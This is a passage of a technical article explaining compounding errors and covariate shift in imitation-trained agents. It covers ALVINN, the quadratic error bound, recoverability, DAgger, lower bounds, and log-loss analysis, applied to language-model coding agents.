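# Compounding errors and covariate shift in agents trained by imitation

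## Behavior cloning and agents that act on their own outputs

Imitation learning trains a machine to do a task from recordings of a person or another system doing it. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the machine attempts the task itself and learns from a score. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) distinguishes the two by whether the human expert evaluates the agent's behavior or demonstrates the task. Behavior cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, trains a model to predict what the demonstrator did in each recorded situation. Engineers have used it for self-driving cars, robot arms and game-playing programs, and more recently for language models that work as agents, taking a series of actions with tools.

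An old and well-known weakness of behavior cloning is that the model learns from situations the demonstrator encountered but has to act in situations that its own actions lead to. Researchers call the difference between these two sets of situations covariate shift. They use the term compounding errors when one mistake makes later mistakes more likely or more serious.

### A coding agent as an example

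Suppose a language model has to fix a software bug, given a written description of the bug and access to a computer that holds the code. At each turn it writes some reasoning and one command, such as opening a file, searching for a function, changing a line or running the tests. The computer executes the command and returns the output, which the model reads before its next turn. After 50 turns the model submits its change, and a suite of tests checks whether the bug is gone. Fifty turns is realistic. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, put the upper end for such tasks at 80 turns. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, allowed 100, though the small models they trained usually stopped within about 40.

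The policy is the rule that maps what the agent has seen so far to its next action. Here the policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to each possible action and then picks one. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, in order: the bug description, the first command, its output, the second command, and so on. The horizon, T, is the number of steps, which is 50 in this case (many papers write H). The demonstrator supplies the behavior to copy, and could be a human programmer, a hand-written program or a stronger AI model. When it is a stronger model, the demonstrator is usually called the teacher and the model that learns from it the student.

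Reward is the number that scores an attempt. The coding agent's reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail, and it arrives once, at the end. Other tasks pay out at every step, as when a simulated robot earns a point for each moment it keeps walking. If J(π) stands for the total reward that a policy π earns on average, then the aim of imitation, in the formal treatment by Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, is to make the gap

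$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi)$$

as small as possible, where π* is the demonstrator's policy and π̂ the learned one. The learner never observes the reward. It has only the recorded situations and actions to go on, and must do well on a score that nobody shows it. Nor does the demonstrator have to be any good: by this yardstick, a policy that matches a mediocre programmer has succeeded completely.

### From demonstrations to a supervised dataset

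Each turn of a recorded run by the demonstrator becomes one training example. The first example has the bug description as its input and the demonstrator's first command as its target. The second adds the first command and its output to the input, and its target is the second command. By turn 50, the input contains everything that came before. A thousand 50-turn runs yield 50,000 examples, but examples from the same run overlap heavily, so together they carry less information than 50,000 independent examples would.

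From here on the training is ordinary supervised learning. In the most basic version, which Foster and colleagues take as their starting point, the learner looks for the policy that disagrees least often with the demonstrator across n recorded runs:

$$\hat L(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\{\pi(s_t^i) \neq a_t^i\}$$

Here $s_t^i$ is the situation, or state, at step t of run i, $a_t^i$ is the demonstrator's action there, and the indicator **1** equals one for a mismatch and zero for a match. The per-step error, ε, is the average mismatch on new runs by the same demonstrator. If ε is 0.02, the policy would choose a different action from the demonstrator at one in 50 steps, on average, in those runs.

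That definition measures ε only on the demonstrator's own states. For many uses of supervised learning, this condition is harmless. If a program that sorts X-rays misreads one, the mistake doesn't change the next X-ray. The coding agent's actions, however, determine what it reads next. Say the demonstrator always opened the file with the bug in it at turn 6, and the copy opens a neighboring file with a similar name. The input at turn 7 now contains the wrong code. The agent should back out and search again, but the demonstrator never had to do that, so the dataset may hold no example of it. If the agent goes on to edit the wrong file and then tries to work out why a test still fails, each turn takes it further from anything in its training data, where a low ε doesn't guarantee that it will behave well. In the worst case, the total cost over a task grows with the square of T. *Teaching Agents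 in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on web-browsing agents, applies this bound to language models trained in this way.

The drift can happen even when the student makes no clear mistakes. In *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, a plain-language account of the 2025 paper, Lauffer points out that a student that takes a different but reasonable route to the fix also ends up with a history unlike any the teacher produced.

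Lauffer and colleagues measured the effect in two student models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, trained to clone runs of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They collected 50 runs from each model on ten bug-fixing problems and used a separate text-embedding model to turn the history at every turn into a list of numbers. They then computed a statistical distance between the students' histories and the teacher's. It dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose steeply until turn 30, and kept rising more slowly after that. Random subsets of the teacher's own runs stayed close to one another throughout, so natural variation between runs doesn't fully explain the growth. The larger student drifted about as much as the smaller one. This is good evidence that covariate shift happens in cloned language models, but weaker evidence that it does harm, because the distance could grow whether a student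 is lost or is just working differently from the teacher.

### ALVINN

The problem is older than language models. In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a small network that steered a converted Chevy van. The first version learned from 1,200 computer-generated road scenes. Pomerleau already warned in *ALVINN* that a network learning from a human driver would need to see how to return to the middle of the road after a mistake, as well as how to drive accurately.

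Pomerleau soon switched to live training, with the camera image as input and the driver's current steering as the target. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990), he explained that a person steers down the center of the road, so the training images never show the road from anywhere else. When driving alone, the network would sometimes stray off center and have no example to follow.

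The first idea was to have the driver swerve on purpose so that the network could learn to steer back. Pomerleau explains in *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving* that this was dropped because the network would also learn to leave the road unless someone switched off learning during the outward half of each swerve, and because swerving was slow to repeat in enough places and dangerous in traffic. Instead, software shifted and rotated each image to make 14 more, showing the road as if the van stood up to 1.25 meters to one side or pointed up to 6 degrees off course. For each new image, it calculated the steering that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been heading for. About five minutes of human driving at 4 miles per hour was then enough training for the van to drive itself at up to 20 miles per hour, including on stretches of road it had not covered before.

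The synthetic views also introduced a mismatch between training images and real ones. Shifting an image leaves a blank strip at its edge, and the first method of filling that strip smeared the lane markings sideways. The length of the smear correlated with the correct steering direction, so the network learned to rely on it and drove poorly on real roads, where there was no smear. A more realistic fill reduced steering error by 37% on 100 test images.

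ALVINN's remedy relied on geometry to compute both how the road would look from a meter to the left and the correct steering response. No method that simple can predict what a terminal will print after a wrong edit to a program, so someone usually has to make the edit, run the program, and then find a good next step.

### Language models as policies

The same vocabulary fits both systems, though the entries differ in ways that matter.

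| Term | ALVINN | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | One camera image of 30 by 32 pixels | The bug description and every earlier turn and output |
| Action | A steering direction | A turn (reasoning plus a command), or a single token |
| Demonstrator | A human driver | A programmer or a stronger model |
| Reward | None in training | 1 if the tests pass, otherwise 0; cloning does not use it |
| Horizon | About 2,250 images for half a mile at 20 mph | 50 turns, or thousands of tokens |

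ALVINN's state was a single picture. Once the van was back in the middle of the road, the earlier error had left no trace in the input. The language model's state, in the notation of Li and colleagues, is the whole interaction so far:

$$s_t = (x, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

where x is the task, each a is an action and each o is what the computer returned. An agent that makes a bad edit at turn 9 can undo it at turn 15, but both the edit and the muddled reasoning behind it normally stay in the text that the model reads from then on. Lauffer and colleagues accordingly locate covariate shift in two places, the state of the code and the agent's own past output.

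The choice of action is partly a matter of bookkeeping. Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and the probability of a whole turn is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Counting mismatches between whole turns would make little sense, since two turns can differ in wording and do the same thing. Developers train with the log loss instead, adding up over every token j of every turn t the penalty

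$$-\log \pi_\theta(a_{t,j} \mid s_t, a_{t,<j})$$

in which θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. If the model gave the demonstrated token a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1; if it gave 0.01, the penalty is 4.6. Language models learn from web text with this same loss. Further training of a pretrained model to reproduce given examples goes by the name of supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, and Li and colleagues describe SFT on a teacher's trajectories as "exactly behavior cloning". *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) sets up the training of its bug-fixing agents in the same way, as pairs of a history and the response that followed.

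The tokens included in the sum vary a little. According to *ACC* (2026), standard practice is to leave out the computer's replies, so the agent learns to choose commands without having to predict their output. Some teams train on the commands alone. The default in *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* also includes the reasoning and weights every token equally, so a filler word in the reasoning counts as much as part of the command the computer will execute. A model can therefore have a low average loss and still choose badly at the few tokens that determine whether the run succeeds.

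Any claim about how errors grow with the horizon T also needs to state the unit of T. Fifty turns of 200 tokens each give a horizon of 50 if T counts turns and 10,000 if it counts tokens, and the error rate per token will be far smaller than the error rate per turn.

### What counts as imitation-only

An imitation-only agent is trained entirely to predict given data, with no reinforcement learning at any stage of its own training. Pretraining on web text and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on recorded runs both count as predicting given data.

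Whether an agent is trained by imitation or by reinforcement learning matters for regulation. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed barring developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. Michael Cohen, in a podcast interview with Jakub Kraus, called long-horizon reinforcement learners the central example of such agents. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that advanced imitators of humans would probably not cause human extinction. A rule that permitted imitation but forbade reinforcement learning on agent tasks would sacrifice little capability if imitation-only agents can carry out long tasks, but a great deal if their errors compound.

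Such a rule would have to cover some awkward cases. For example, developers commonly discard failed demonstrations. For their SFT baseline, Li and colleagues had the teacher attempt 2,338 programming tasks and kept the 684 runs whose final code passed the tests. The reward had some influence on training, because it determined which runs the student was trained on. Li and colleagues treat the filter as a change to the dataset, which seems right as long as the runs come from a source other than the student. That description no longer fits when a model repeatedly generates its own attempts and trains on the successes. In Li and colleagues' common framework, reinforcement learning raises or lowers the probability of the model's own actions according to how well they turned out. Training on one's own successes is a crude version of this, with a weight of one for successes and zero for failures.

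A teacher may itself have been trained by reinforcement learning. In the control experiments of Foster and colleagues, the demonstrators were policies trained on reward, and the students cloned them without seeing any reward. Those students are imitation-only by the definition above, which depends only on the learner's own training. Cohen and Hutter's safety argument is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did would be a very poor imitation of a human. But this argument does not apply when the system being imitated is another AI whose behavior was shaped by reward.

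The last unclear case is the starting model. Both software-engineering teams began with instruction-tuned models from the Qwen family, which their developer had already trained on more than web text. That stage often includes reinforcement learning. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all cutting-edge language models of the time as reinforcement learning agents built on a purely predictive base, which Cohen called an "unholy hybrid" in the interview with Kraus. Fine-tuning such a model on demonstrations is behavior cloning, but the finished agent fails the definition if any earlier stage used reward. Oddly, this means that a fresh base model trained to copy a reward-trained teacher meets the definition, while a fine-tuned version of the teacher itself does not, even if the two end up behaving alike. A score reported for "SFT only" can also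 reflect skills that the starting model acquired through reinforcement learning.

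## Why errors can grow with the square of task length

Most warnings about cloned agents on long tasks rest on a theorem proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010). For a policy that nearly always agrees with its demonstrator on the demonstrator's own runs, the theorem bounds how much worse than the demonstrator the policy can do when it acts alone. This bound grows with the square of the number of steps.

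The theorem deals in costs rather than rewards, so J(π) here stands for the total cost that a policy π runs up on average, and lower is better. Each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the per-step error of the copy, π̂, on the states that the demonstrator, π*, visits. Then, in the form that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, gave later that year,

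$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^\star) + T^2\epsilon$$

### Where the two factors of T come from

A short way to prove this is to imagine the demonstrator and the copy starting the same task in the same state, with every random event in the environment turning out the same way for both. Suppose also that the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state. As long as the two choose the same actions, they stay in the same state and incur the same loss.

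Let $\epsilon_t$ be the chance that the copy would disagree with the demonstrator in the state the demonstrator reaches at step t. The per-step error ε is the average of $\epsilon_t$ over the T steps. Until the first disagreement, the copy visits the same states as the demonstrator, so the chance that the first disagreement happens at step t is at most $\epsilon_t$.

After the first disagreement, the error rate on the demonstrator's states puts no limit on what the copy might do. The proof therefore has to allow for the worst, which is a cost of 1 at every remaining step while the demonstrator pays nothing. Counting step t itself, T − t + 1 steps remain. Adding up over all the steps at which the first disagreement could come gives

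$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^\star)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\;=\;T^2\epsilon$$

One factor of the task length T comes from the number of steps at which the agent can make its first mistake, and the other comes from the number of later steps that the mistake can spoil.

Replacing every T − t + 1 with T loosens the bound. If the copy is equally error-prone at every step, the middle expression equals εT(T + 1)/2, about half of T²ε. Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal (2025), in *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL*, lecture notes from a course Bagnell taught at Carnegie Mellon, get εT(T − 1)/2 because they start counting the damage one step later.

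The same two factors appear in tasks with no fixed end. For these, theorists usually weight a reward k steps away by γ^k, with γ a little below 1. The effective horizon is then 1/(1 − γ), or 100 steps if γ is 0.99. In *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning*, Xu, Li and Yu (2019) bounded how far the copy's states can drift from the demonstrator's, which gives one factor of the horizon. They then added up the reward the copy can lose through that drift, which gives the other.

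### A task with no way back

Some very simple tasks come close to the bound. Suppose an agent is either on course or lost. While it is on course, the demonstrator's action has a cost of 0 and keeps it on course, and any other action makes it lost. Once it is lost, every action has a cost of 1 and leaves it lost. A coding agent would be lost in roughly this sense if it deleted the only copy of the program it was supposed to repair.

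Say the copy slips with probability ε at each step while it is on course. It makes its first slip at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and then pays 1 for each of the T − t + 1 steps that remain. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, write the expected cost as the sum

$$T\epsilon+(T-1)\,\epsilon(1-\epsilon)+\cdots+\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{T-1}$$

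With ε = 0.001, or one slip per thousand steps, the sum is about 4.9 for a task of 100 steps and about 368 for a task of 1,000. Making the task ten times as long makes the sum about 75 times as large.

An ordinary classifier with the same error rate makes only Tε errors on average, because its mistakes don't affect later inputs. The program that sorts X-rays would average 0.1 errors in 100 images and 1 error in 1,000.

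| Steps (T) | Ordinary classifier, Tε | Task with no way back | Bound, T²ε | Highest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9,001 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

Ross and Bagnell's own example also lets one slip ruin a run, and it uses up the bound completely. Ross and colleagues give its cost as

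$$(1-\epsilon T)\,J(\pi^\star)+T^2\epsilon$$

This is the average loss for a copy that fails for the whole run with probability εT and otherwise does as well as the demonstrator. A copy that makes all its mistakes at the first step behaves this way. With 100 steps and an ε of 0.001, it would make a mistake at step 1 in one run out of ten and act perfectly in the rest, which averages one mistake per thousand steps. Each mistake wastes all 100 steps, so the copy loses an average of 10 steps per run, twice as many as when the same number of mistakes is spread evenly across the steps. Two policies with the same ε can therefore lose different amounts, depending on when they tend to make mistakes.

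Mistakes can grow faster than task length even when the trap is temporary. Ross and colleagues also cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time, using its own last output as input. The formula for its expected number of mistakes fits a task where one error makes every later output wrong until another error happens to cancel it. At ε = 0.001, the formula gives 4.7 mistakes in 100 outputs and 284 in 1,000, about 60 times as many for a sequence ten times longer.

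In the last row of the table, the bound exceeds the highest possible cost. Each step costs at most 1, so a policy's total cost cannot exceed T, and the theorem adds no information once T²ε reaches T. This happens when Tε = 1, which means the copy averages one disagreement per demonstrator run. Rajaraman and colleagues therefore write the bound as the smaller of T and T²ε. For the 50-turn coding agent, an ε of 0.02 is enough to make the bound uninformative. The theorem then gives no guarantee, but the agent need not fail on every turn. Even in the task with no way back, it would spend about 19 of its 50 turns lost, on average.

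The square also depends on how cost is measured. It arises because each step can add up to 1 to the total cost, so the maximum total grows with task length. With the coding agent's all-or-nothing score, a mistake adds at most 1 whenever it happens. Replacing T − t + 1 with 1 in the derivation gives Tε, so the chance of failing where the demonstrator would have succeeded grows at most in proportion to length. This bound is no more reassuring, because Tε out of a possible 1 is the same fraction as T²ε out of a possible T. A claim that errors grow quadratically therefore refers to total cost over a run, and doesn't imply that the failure rate on a pass-or-fail task grows with the square of its length.

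### Recoverability

The derivation charges the copy in full for every step after its first mistake, but many mistakes cost much less than that. Recoverability is a measure of how little a single wrong action costs if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. To define it, let Q(s, a) be the expected cost of the rest of the task when the agent takes action a in state s and the demonstrator chooses every action from then on. Then let u be a number such that

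$$Q(s,a)-Q(s,\pi^\star(s))\;\le\;u$$

for every state s that the agent might reach and every action a. A small u means that mistakes are recoverable.

Duisterhof and colleagues compare a walker on a wide, flat field with one on a narrow mountain ridge. Both may misstep equally often, but a misstep on the field barely matters, while one on the ridge can be fatal. Real tasks usually contain both kinds of mistake. A coding agent that opens the wrong file wastes a turn or two, whereas one that overwrites work it can't restore may fail the whole task. Since u covers the worst action in any state the agent might reach, a few states where a mistake can be disastrous are enough to make u large. In the task with no way back, u is as large as T.

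Even when u is small, a cloned policy can do badly, because u is defined as if the demonstrator takes over after a mistake, when in practice the copy stays in control. Ross and colleagues saw this when they trained a simple controller to play a version of Super Mario Bros. by copying a near-optimal planning program. The planner always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the training data had no examples of getting free from one. The copy often ended up pressed against an obstacle and stayed there. The planner could presumably have freed Mario within moments, so the mistake was minor by the definition of u, but it kept the copy from completing much of the stage.

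For recoverability to help, the copy has to behave well in the states it reaches itself. Suppose that its error rate on those states is ε′. Ross and colleagues showed that its extra cost is then at most uTε′, using a chain of relays. In each relay the copy acts for some number of steps and the demonstrator finishes the task. A relay with the handover at the very start is the demonstrator's own policy, and a relay with the handover at the very end is the copy's. Moving the handover one step later changes only who acts at that single step. If copy and demonstrator agree there, the cost stays the same. If they disagree, it rises by at most u, because the demonstrator handles everything afterwards in both relays. Adding up the T changes gives

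$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^\star)\;\le\;u\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon'_t\;=\;uT\epsilon'$$

where $\epsilon'_t$ is the chance of disagreement in the state that the copy has reached at step t. Each mistake now costs u instead of the whole remainder of the task. If u is 2 and ε′ is 0.001, a task of 1,000 steps costs at most 2 more than the demonstrator's run. When u is as large as T, the formula turns back into the quadratic one.

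### DAgger

It is hard to get a low error rate on the states the copy will reach, because those states depend on the policy, and training changes the policy. Ross and Bagnell's first answer was forward training, which trains a separate policy for each step of the task. The policy for step 1 comes from ordinary cloning. The developer runs it, asks the demonstrator what to do in the states it reaches, trains the policy for step 2 on the answers, and continues this way to step T. Each policy therefore learns from the situations it will face. But a task of 1,000 steps needs 1,000 policies, trained in order, and the developer has nothing usable until the last one is trained.

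Ross, Gordon and Bagnell replaced this with a method that trains a single policy. They named it DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. Collect demonstrations and train a policy on them by behavior cloning.
2. Run the current policy on the task and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator which action it would take in each of those states. The learner's own actions still determine what happens next.
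4. Add these states and answers to all the data from earlier rounds.
5. Train a new policy on the combined data and go back to step 2.
6. After N rounds, keep the policy that does best in a separate test.

In DAgger, the demonstrator provides the kind of correction that Pomerleau had to compute for ALVINN. The demonstrator can also take some of the actions in early rounds, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the dataset with states that later policies will never visit.

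The guarantee treats the rounds as a repeated prediction problem. In each round the learner commits to a policy, the policy generates states, and the learner's loss is that policy's error on those states. Retraining on all the data so far means choosing the policy that would have done best in the earlier rounds. For some well-behaved loss functions, mathematicians had already shown that this strategy has no regret: over many rounds, its average loss approaches the loss of the best single policy in hindsight. Call that loss ε_N. Since the average is close to ε_N or lower, at least one of the N policies must have an error rate near or below ε_N on states that it generated itself. Substituting that rate into the relay bound gives

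$$J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^\star)+uT\epsilon_N+O(1)$$

where O(1) is an amount that doesn't grow with T. The number of rounds this takes grows roughly in proportion to uT. If mistakes are recoverable, so that u stays about the same as tasks get longer, total loss grows in a straight line with T.

ε_N is the best error rate that any single policy achieves on the whole mixture of states from every round. It may be higher than the ε of plain cloning because the policy has to match the demonstrator in awkward situations as well as normal ones. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, roughly one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and the training loss of a large neural network doesn't have that shape.

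Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game, Super Tux Kart, with a human demonstrator. The learner used a simple linear formula to turn a shrunken screen image into a steering direction. The track floats in space, so a steering error can send the kart over the edge. Each round of training added one lap, or about 1,000 data points. Plain cloning didn't improve as the human drove more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and contained little about recovering from mistakes. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which gradually mixes learned policies into the demonstrator's, the kart still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after 15.

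In the Mario experiment, DAgger's policies travelled about 3,000 units on average, in stages that averaged a little over 4,200 units. They far outperformed plain cloning, which again stopped improving as the planner supplied more data. DAgger's later rounds of data included many states in which Mario was stuck against an obstacle, along with the planner's actions for getting free.

The gain was much smaller in a third test, on reading handwritten words letter by letter. A classifier that took the current letter's image and the previous letter as input reached 83.6% accuracy when trained with correct previous letters, and 85.5% with DAgger. Earlier mistakes couldn't change the image, which made up most of the input. Covariate shift did the most harm in the games, where the learner's actions determined nearly everything it saw next.

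These demonstrations of the mechanism are convincing, but the learners were tiny by modern standards. A linear formula probably can't reproduce a human driver's steering however much data it gets, so some error was bound to remain. Li and colleagues have since adapted DAgger to language-model agents, using a stronger model to answer the learner's queries. Answering such queries is a serious obstacle for a human demonstrator. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues point out in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) that a person has to supply quick, precise controls for a machine that isn't responding to their input.

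### Why queries to the demonstrator don't remove the worst case

DAgger's guarantee depends on u, which raises the question of whether a cleverer algorithm could do without recoverable mistakes. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that none can, unless it has further information about the task. They considered tasks with a finite number of states, |S|, and a learner with N demonstrations. For a deterministic demonstrator, plain behavior cloning loses at most about

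$$\frac{|S|\,T^2}{N}$$

compared with the demonstrator. The number comes straight from the 2010 theorem. A cloned policy can copy the right action in any state that the demonstrations cover, so it errs only in states that they missed. On average those states account for a share of the demonstrator's time no greater than about |S|/N, which takes the place of ε in T²ε.

Rajaraman and colleagues built a family of tasks in which every possible learner loses at least this much, up to a constant factor. Each ordinary state has one right action, which earns a reward and moves the agent to another state drawn at random. All other actions lead to a dead end that gives no reward for the rest of the run. Most ordinary states are rare enough that N demonstrations are likely to miss many of them. When the learner reaches a state that the demonstrations missed, it has to guess, and a wrong guess leads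 to the dead end.

The result holds even for a learner that can run N attempts of its own and ask the demonstrator what to do at every state it visits. The learner can only ask about states it reaches, and if it ignores the demonstrator's advice, it lands in the dead end, where further questions teach it nothing useful. It learns most by following the advice at every step, which only gives it N ordinary demonstrations. In the worst case, then, DAgger has no advantage over behavior cloning. This is consistent with DAgger's guarantee, because u is close to T in these tasks.

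Loss can grow more slowly if the learner knows exactly how every action changes the state, as it might with a perfect simulator. For this setting, Rajaraman and colleagues gave a method whose loss grows no faster than T^1.5 when the demonstrator is deterministic, though running it exactly can take an impractical amount of computation. They also proved that no method can guarantee slower than linear growth in T.

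In the proof, the right action in a state can change from one step to the next, so learning what to do in a state at step 3 doesn't help the learner in the same state at step 40. Each demonstration provides only one example for each step. The proof also assumes that the learner can't infer anything about one state from a similar one. These assumptions are deliberately harsh. A language model that has learned how to undo a bad edit can probably do so at any turn and in many programs it has never seen. The lower bound shows that no method can prevent compounding errors on every task, but it doesn't show that a pretrained model's errors will grow quadratically on a typical task.

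### What the bound takes as given

The 2010 theorem assumes a policy with a per-step error of ε, regardless of how the error arose. Rajaraman and colleagues noted that in Ross and Bagnell's worst-case task, behavior cloning has no loss after a single demonstration. The task has so few states that one demonstration covers everything the policy needs. The example proves that a policy with error ε can lose T²ε, but not that training would produce such a policy.

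More data and better models can lower ε, and the theorem sets no lower limit on it. In the finite-state result, the loss scales with T²/N, so keeping it constant when the task doubles in length takes four times as many demonstrations. Foster and colleagues measured error differently, using log loss over whole trajectories, and under some conditions the quadratic growth disappears.

Other researchers focus more on errors that more data can't remove. A model may lack information its demonstrator had, or be too simple to reproduce the demonstrator's behavior. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies such learners and presents interaction with the environment as a way around quadratic compounding. Swamy (2026) similarly argues in *Efficient Interactive Learning* that errors can compound quadratically when a learner imitates a fixed dataset, and that interaction lets the learner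 train on the situations its own errors lead to.

Spencer and colleagues distinguish three cases. If the model can represent the demonstrator's policy, enough data drives ε to zero and plain cloning works. If it can't, and the demonstrator never visits some of the states that the copy reaches, quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case without further help from the demonstrator. Between these lies a case in which the model is imperfect but the demonstrations cover everything, if only thinly. Let C be the largest ratio between how often the copy visits a state and how often the demonstrator does. The copy's error on its own states is then at most C times its error on the demonstrator's, and the relay bound gives an extra cost of at most

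$$\min(TCu\epsilon,\;T^2\epsilon)$$

With C = 5, u = 2 and ε = 0.001, the performance gap between the agent and the demonstrator over a 1,000-step task is at most 10, compared with 1,000 under the general bound. A demonstrator who sometimes strays and recovers lowers C. Pomerleau planned to have the driver swerve for this purpose, but abandoned the plan.

Spencer and colleagues suspected that this middle case is common in practice. They also found that the simulated tasks researchers then used to compare imitation methods belonged to the easy case, and that plain cloning did very well on them once they stopped restricting the model. Good scores on those tasks were therefore weak evidence that a method had solved compounding errors. They used self-driving as a harder example. A human driver who is braking now was almost always braking a moment ago, so a model that receives its own last action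 as input can score well by repeating it. Its ε on recorded drives is tiny, but if it brakes by mistake once, it may keep braking.

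## When cloning avoids the quadratic penalty

Ross and Bagnell took a per-step error as given and bounded how much reward the policy could lose because of it. Foster and colleagues started from the demonstrations instead, and bounded how much reward a policy trained on them with the log loss could lose. They assumed that the learner's model can reproduce the demonstrator exactly and that it uses the same parameters at every step. For a given number of demonstrations, their bound grows only in proportion to task length if every step gives a reward, and doesn't grow with length if there is a single reward at the end.

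### Counting spoiled runs instead of wrong steps

Let Π be the set of policies that training could produce and |Π| the number of policies in it. Let R be the largest total reward a run can earn, which is 1 for the coding agent and T for a task that pays up to 1 at every step. The older analysis of cloning has two stages. After n demonstrations, the per-step error ε is at most about log|Π|/n. A per-step error of ε can then cost up to RTε, which gives

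$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;RT\cdot\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". When R equals T, the loss grows with the square of T.

Neither stage is loose by itself, but their worst cases involve different patterns of mistakes. Suppose a copy trained on 1,000 demonstrations of a 100-step task has an ε of 0.001. It might get every step wrong in one run out of 1,000, perhaps because that run begins in a situation the demonstrations missed. Or it might make a single mistake in one run out of ten. The second pattern does far more damage if one mistake can ruin a run. But a policy that departs from the demonstrator in one run out of ten would have disagreed with about 100 of the 1,000 demonstrations, so training would have selected a policy that fits them better.

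Foster and colleagues bounded the share of runs that contain any departure from the expert. This removes the older analysis's step of multiplying an average error by T.

### The log loss as a fit to whole trajectories

The probability that a policy π produces a particular run τ is a product of the environment's probabilities and the policy's own:

$$P^{\pi}(\tau)=P(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

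The environment's factors are the same for every policy. Minimizing the log loss, summed over all steps of all demonstrations, therefore picks out the policy under which the recorded runs were most probable. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood estimation, and they have long had bounds on how quickly it approaches the true distribution. Those bounds use the squared Hellinger distance,

$$D_H^2(P,Q)=\sum_{\tau}\left(\sqrt{P(\tau)}-\sqrt{Q(\tau)}\right)^2$$

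which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 2 when they have no run in common. If the demonstrator always produces the same run and the copy reproduces it 90% of the time, the squared distance is about 0.10. At 99%, it is about 0.01. In such simple cases, it roughly equals the chance that the copy departs from the demonstrator.

If Π contains the demonstrator's policy, an assumption known as realizability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the trained policy satisfies

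$$D_H^2\left(P^{\hat\pi},P^{\pi^\star}\right)\;\le\;\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The task length T doesn't appear. For a deterministic demonstrator, Foster and colleagues then proved that

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;4R\cdot D_H^2\left(P^{\hat\pi},P^{\pi^\star}\right)$$

Together these give a loss of at most 8R·log(2|Π|/δ)/n, or R·log|Π|/n without the constants. If training chooses among a million policies and δ is 0.05, then 14,000 demonstrations guarantee a pass rate within one percentage point of the demonstrator's. This number is the same whether the task takes 50 turns or 5,000, provided each demonstration covers the whole task.

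### Why it doesn't matter who is in control

Covariate shift matters in the older analysis because the copy's error rate can differ between the states the demonstrator visits and the states the copy visits. The new proof avoids this problem by using a symmetry between two cases. In the first, the demonstrator performs the task while the copy names the action it would have taken at each step. In the second, the copy performs the task and the demonstrator names the actions. The chance of at least one disagreement is exactly the same in both cases, even though the number of disagreements may be very different.

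The reason is that the chance of agreeing throughout a run is

$$\sum_{\tau}P(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi^\star(a_t\mid s_t)\,\hat\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

As long as the two policies choose the same action, the environment responds the same way whichever one is in control. Swapping them therefore doesn't change the formula for ρ, the chance of any disagreement.

Runs without a disagreement earn the same reward for both policies, and each of the other runs loses at most R, so the gap is at most Rρ. For a deterministic demonstrator, ρ is at most four times the squared Hellinger distance. Because the bound already allows for a loss of R in every run where the copy departs from the demonstrator, it doesn't depend on whether the copy can recover, and it holds even in the task where recovery is impossible.

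The log loss isn't strictly necessary for this. If every policy in Π is deterministic and training finds one that matches every demonstrated action, counting mismatches gives the same rate, as Foster and colleagues showed. But if training leaves an average mismatch of ε per step, the lost reward can again reach RTε. With the log loss, an imperfect fit adds only R times the remaining log loss. This comparison somewhat favors the log loss, because the remaining log loss is summed over the whole run, while the mismatch is averaged over steps.

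### Where quadratic growth survives

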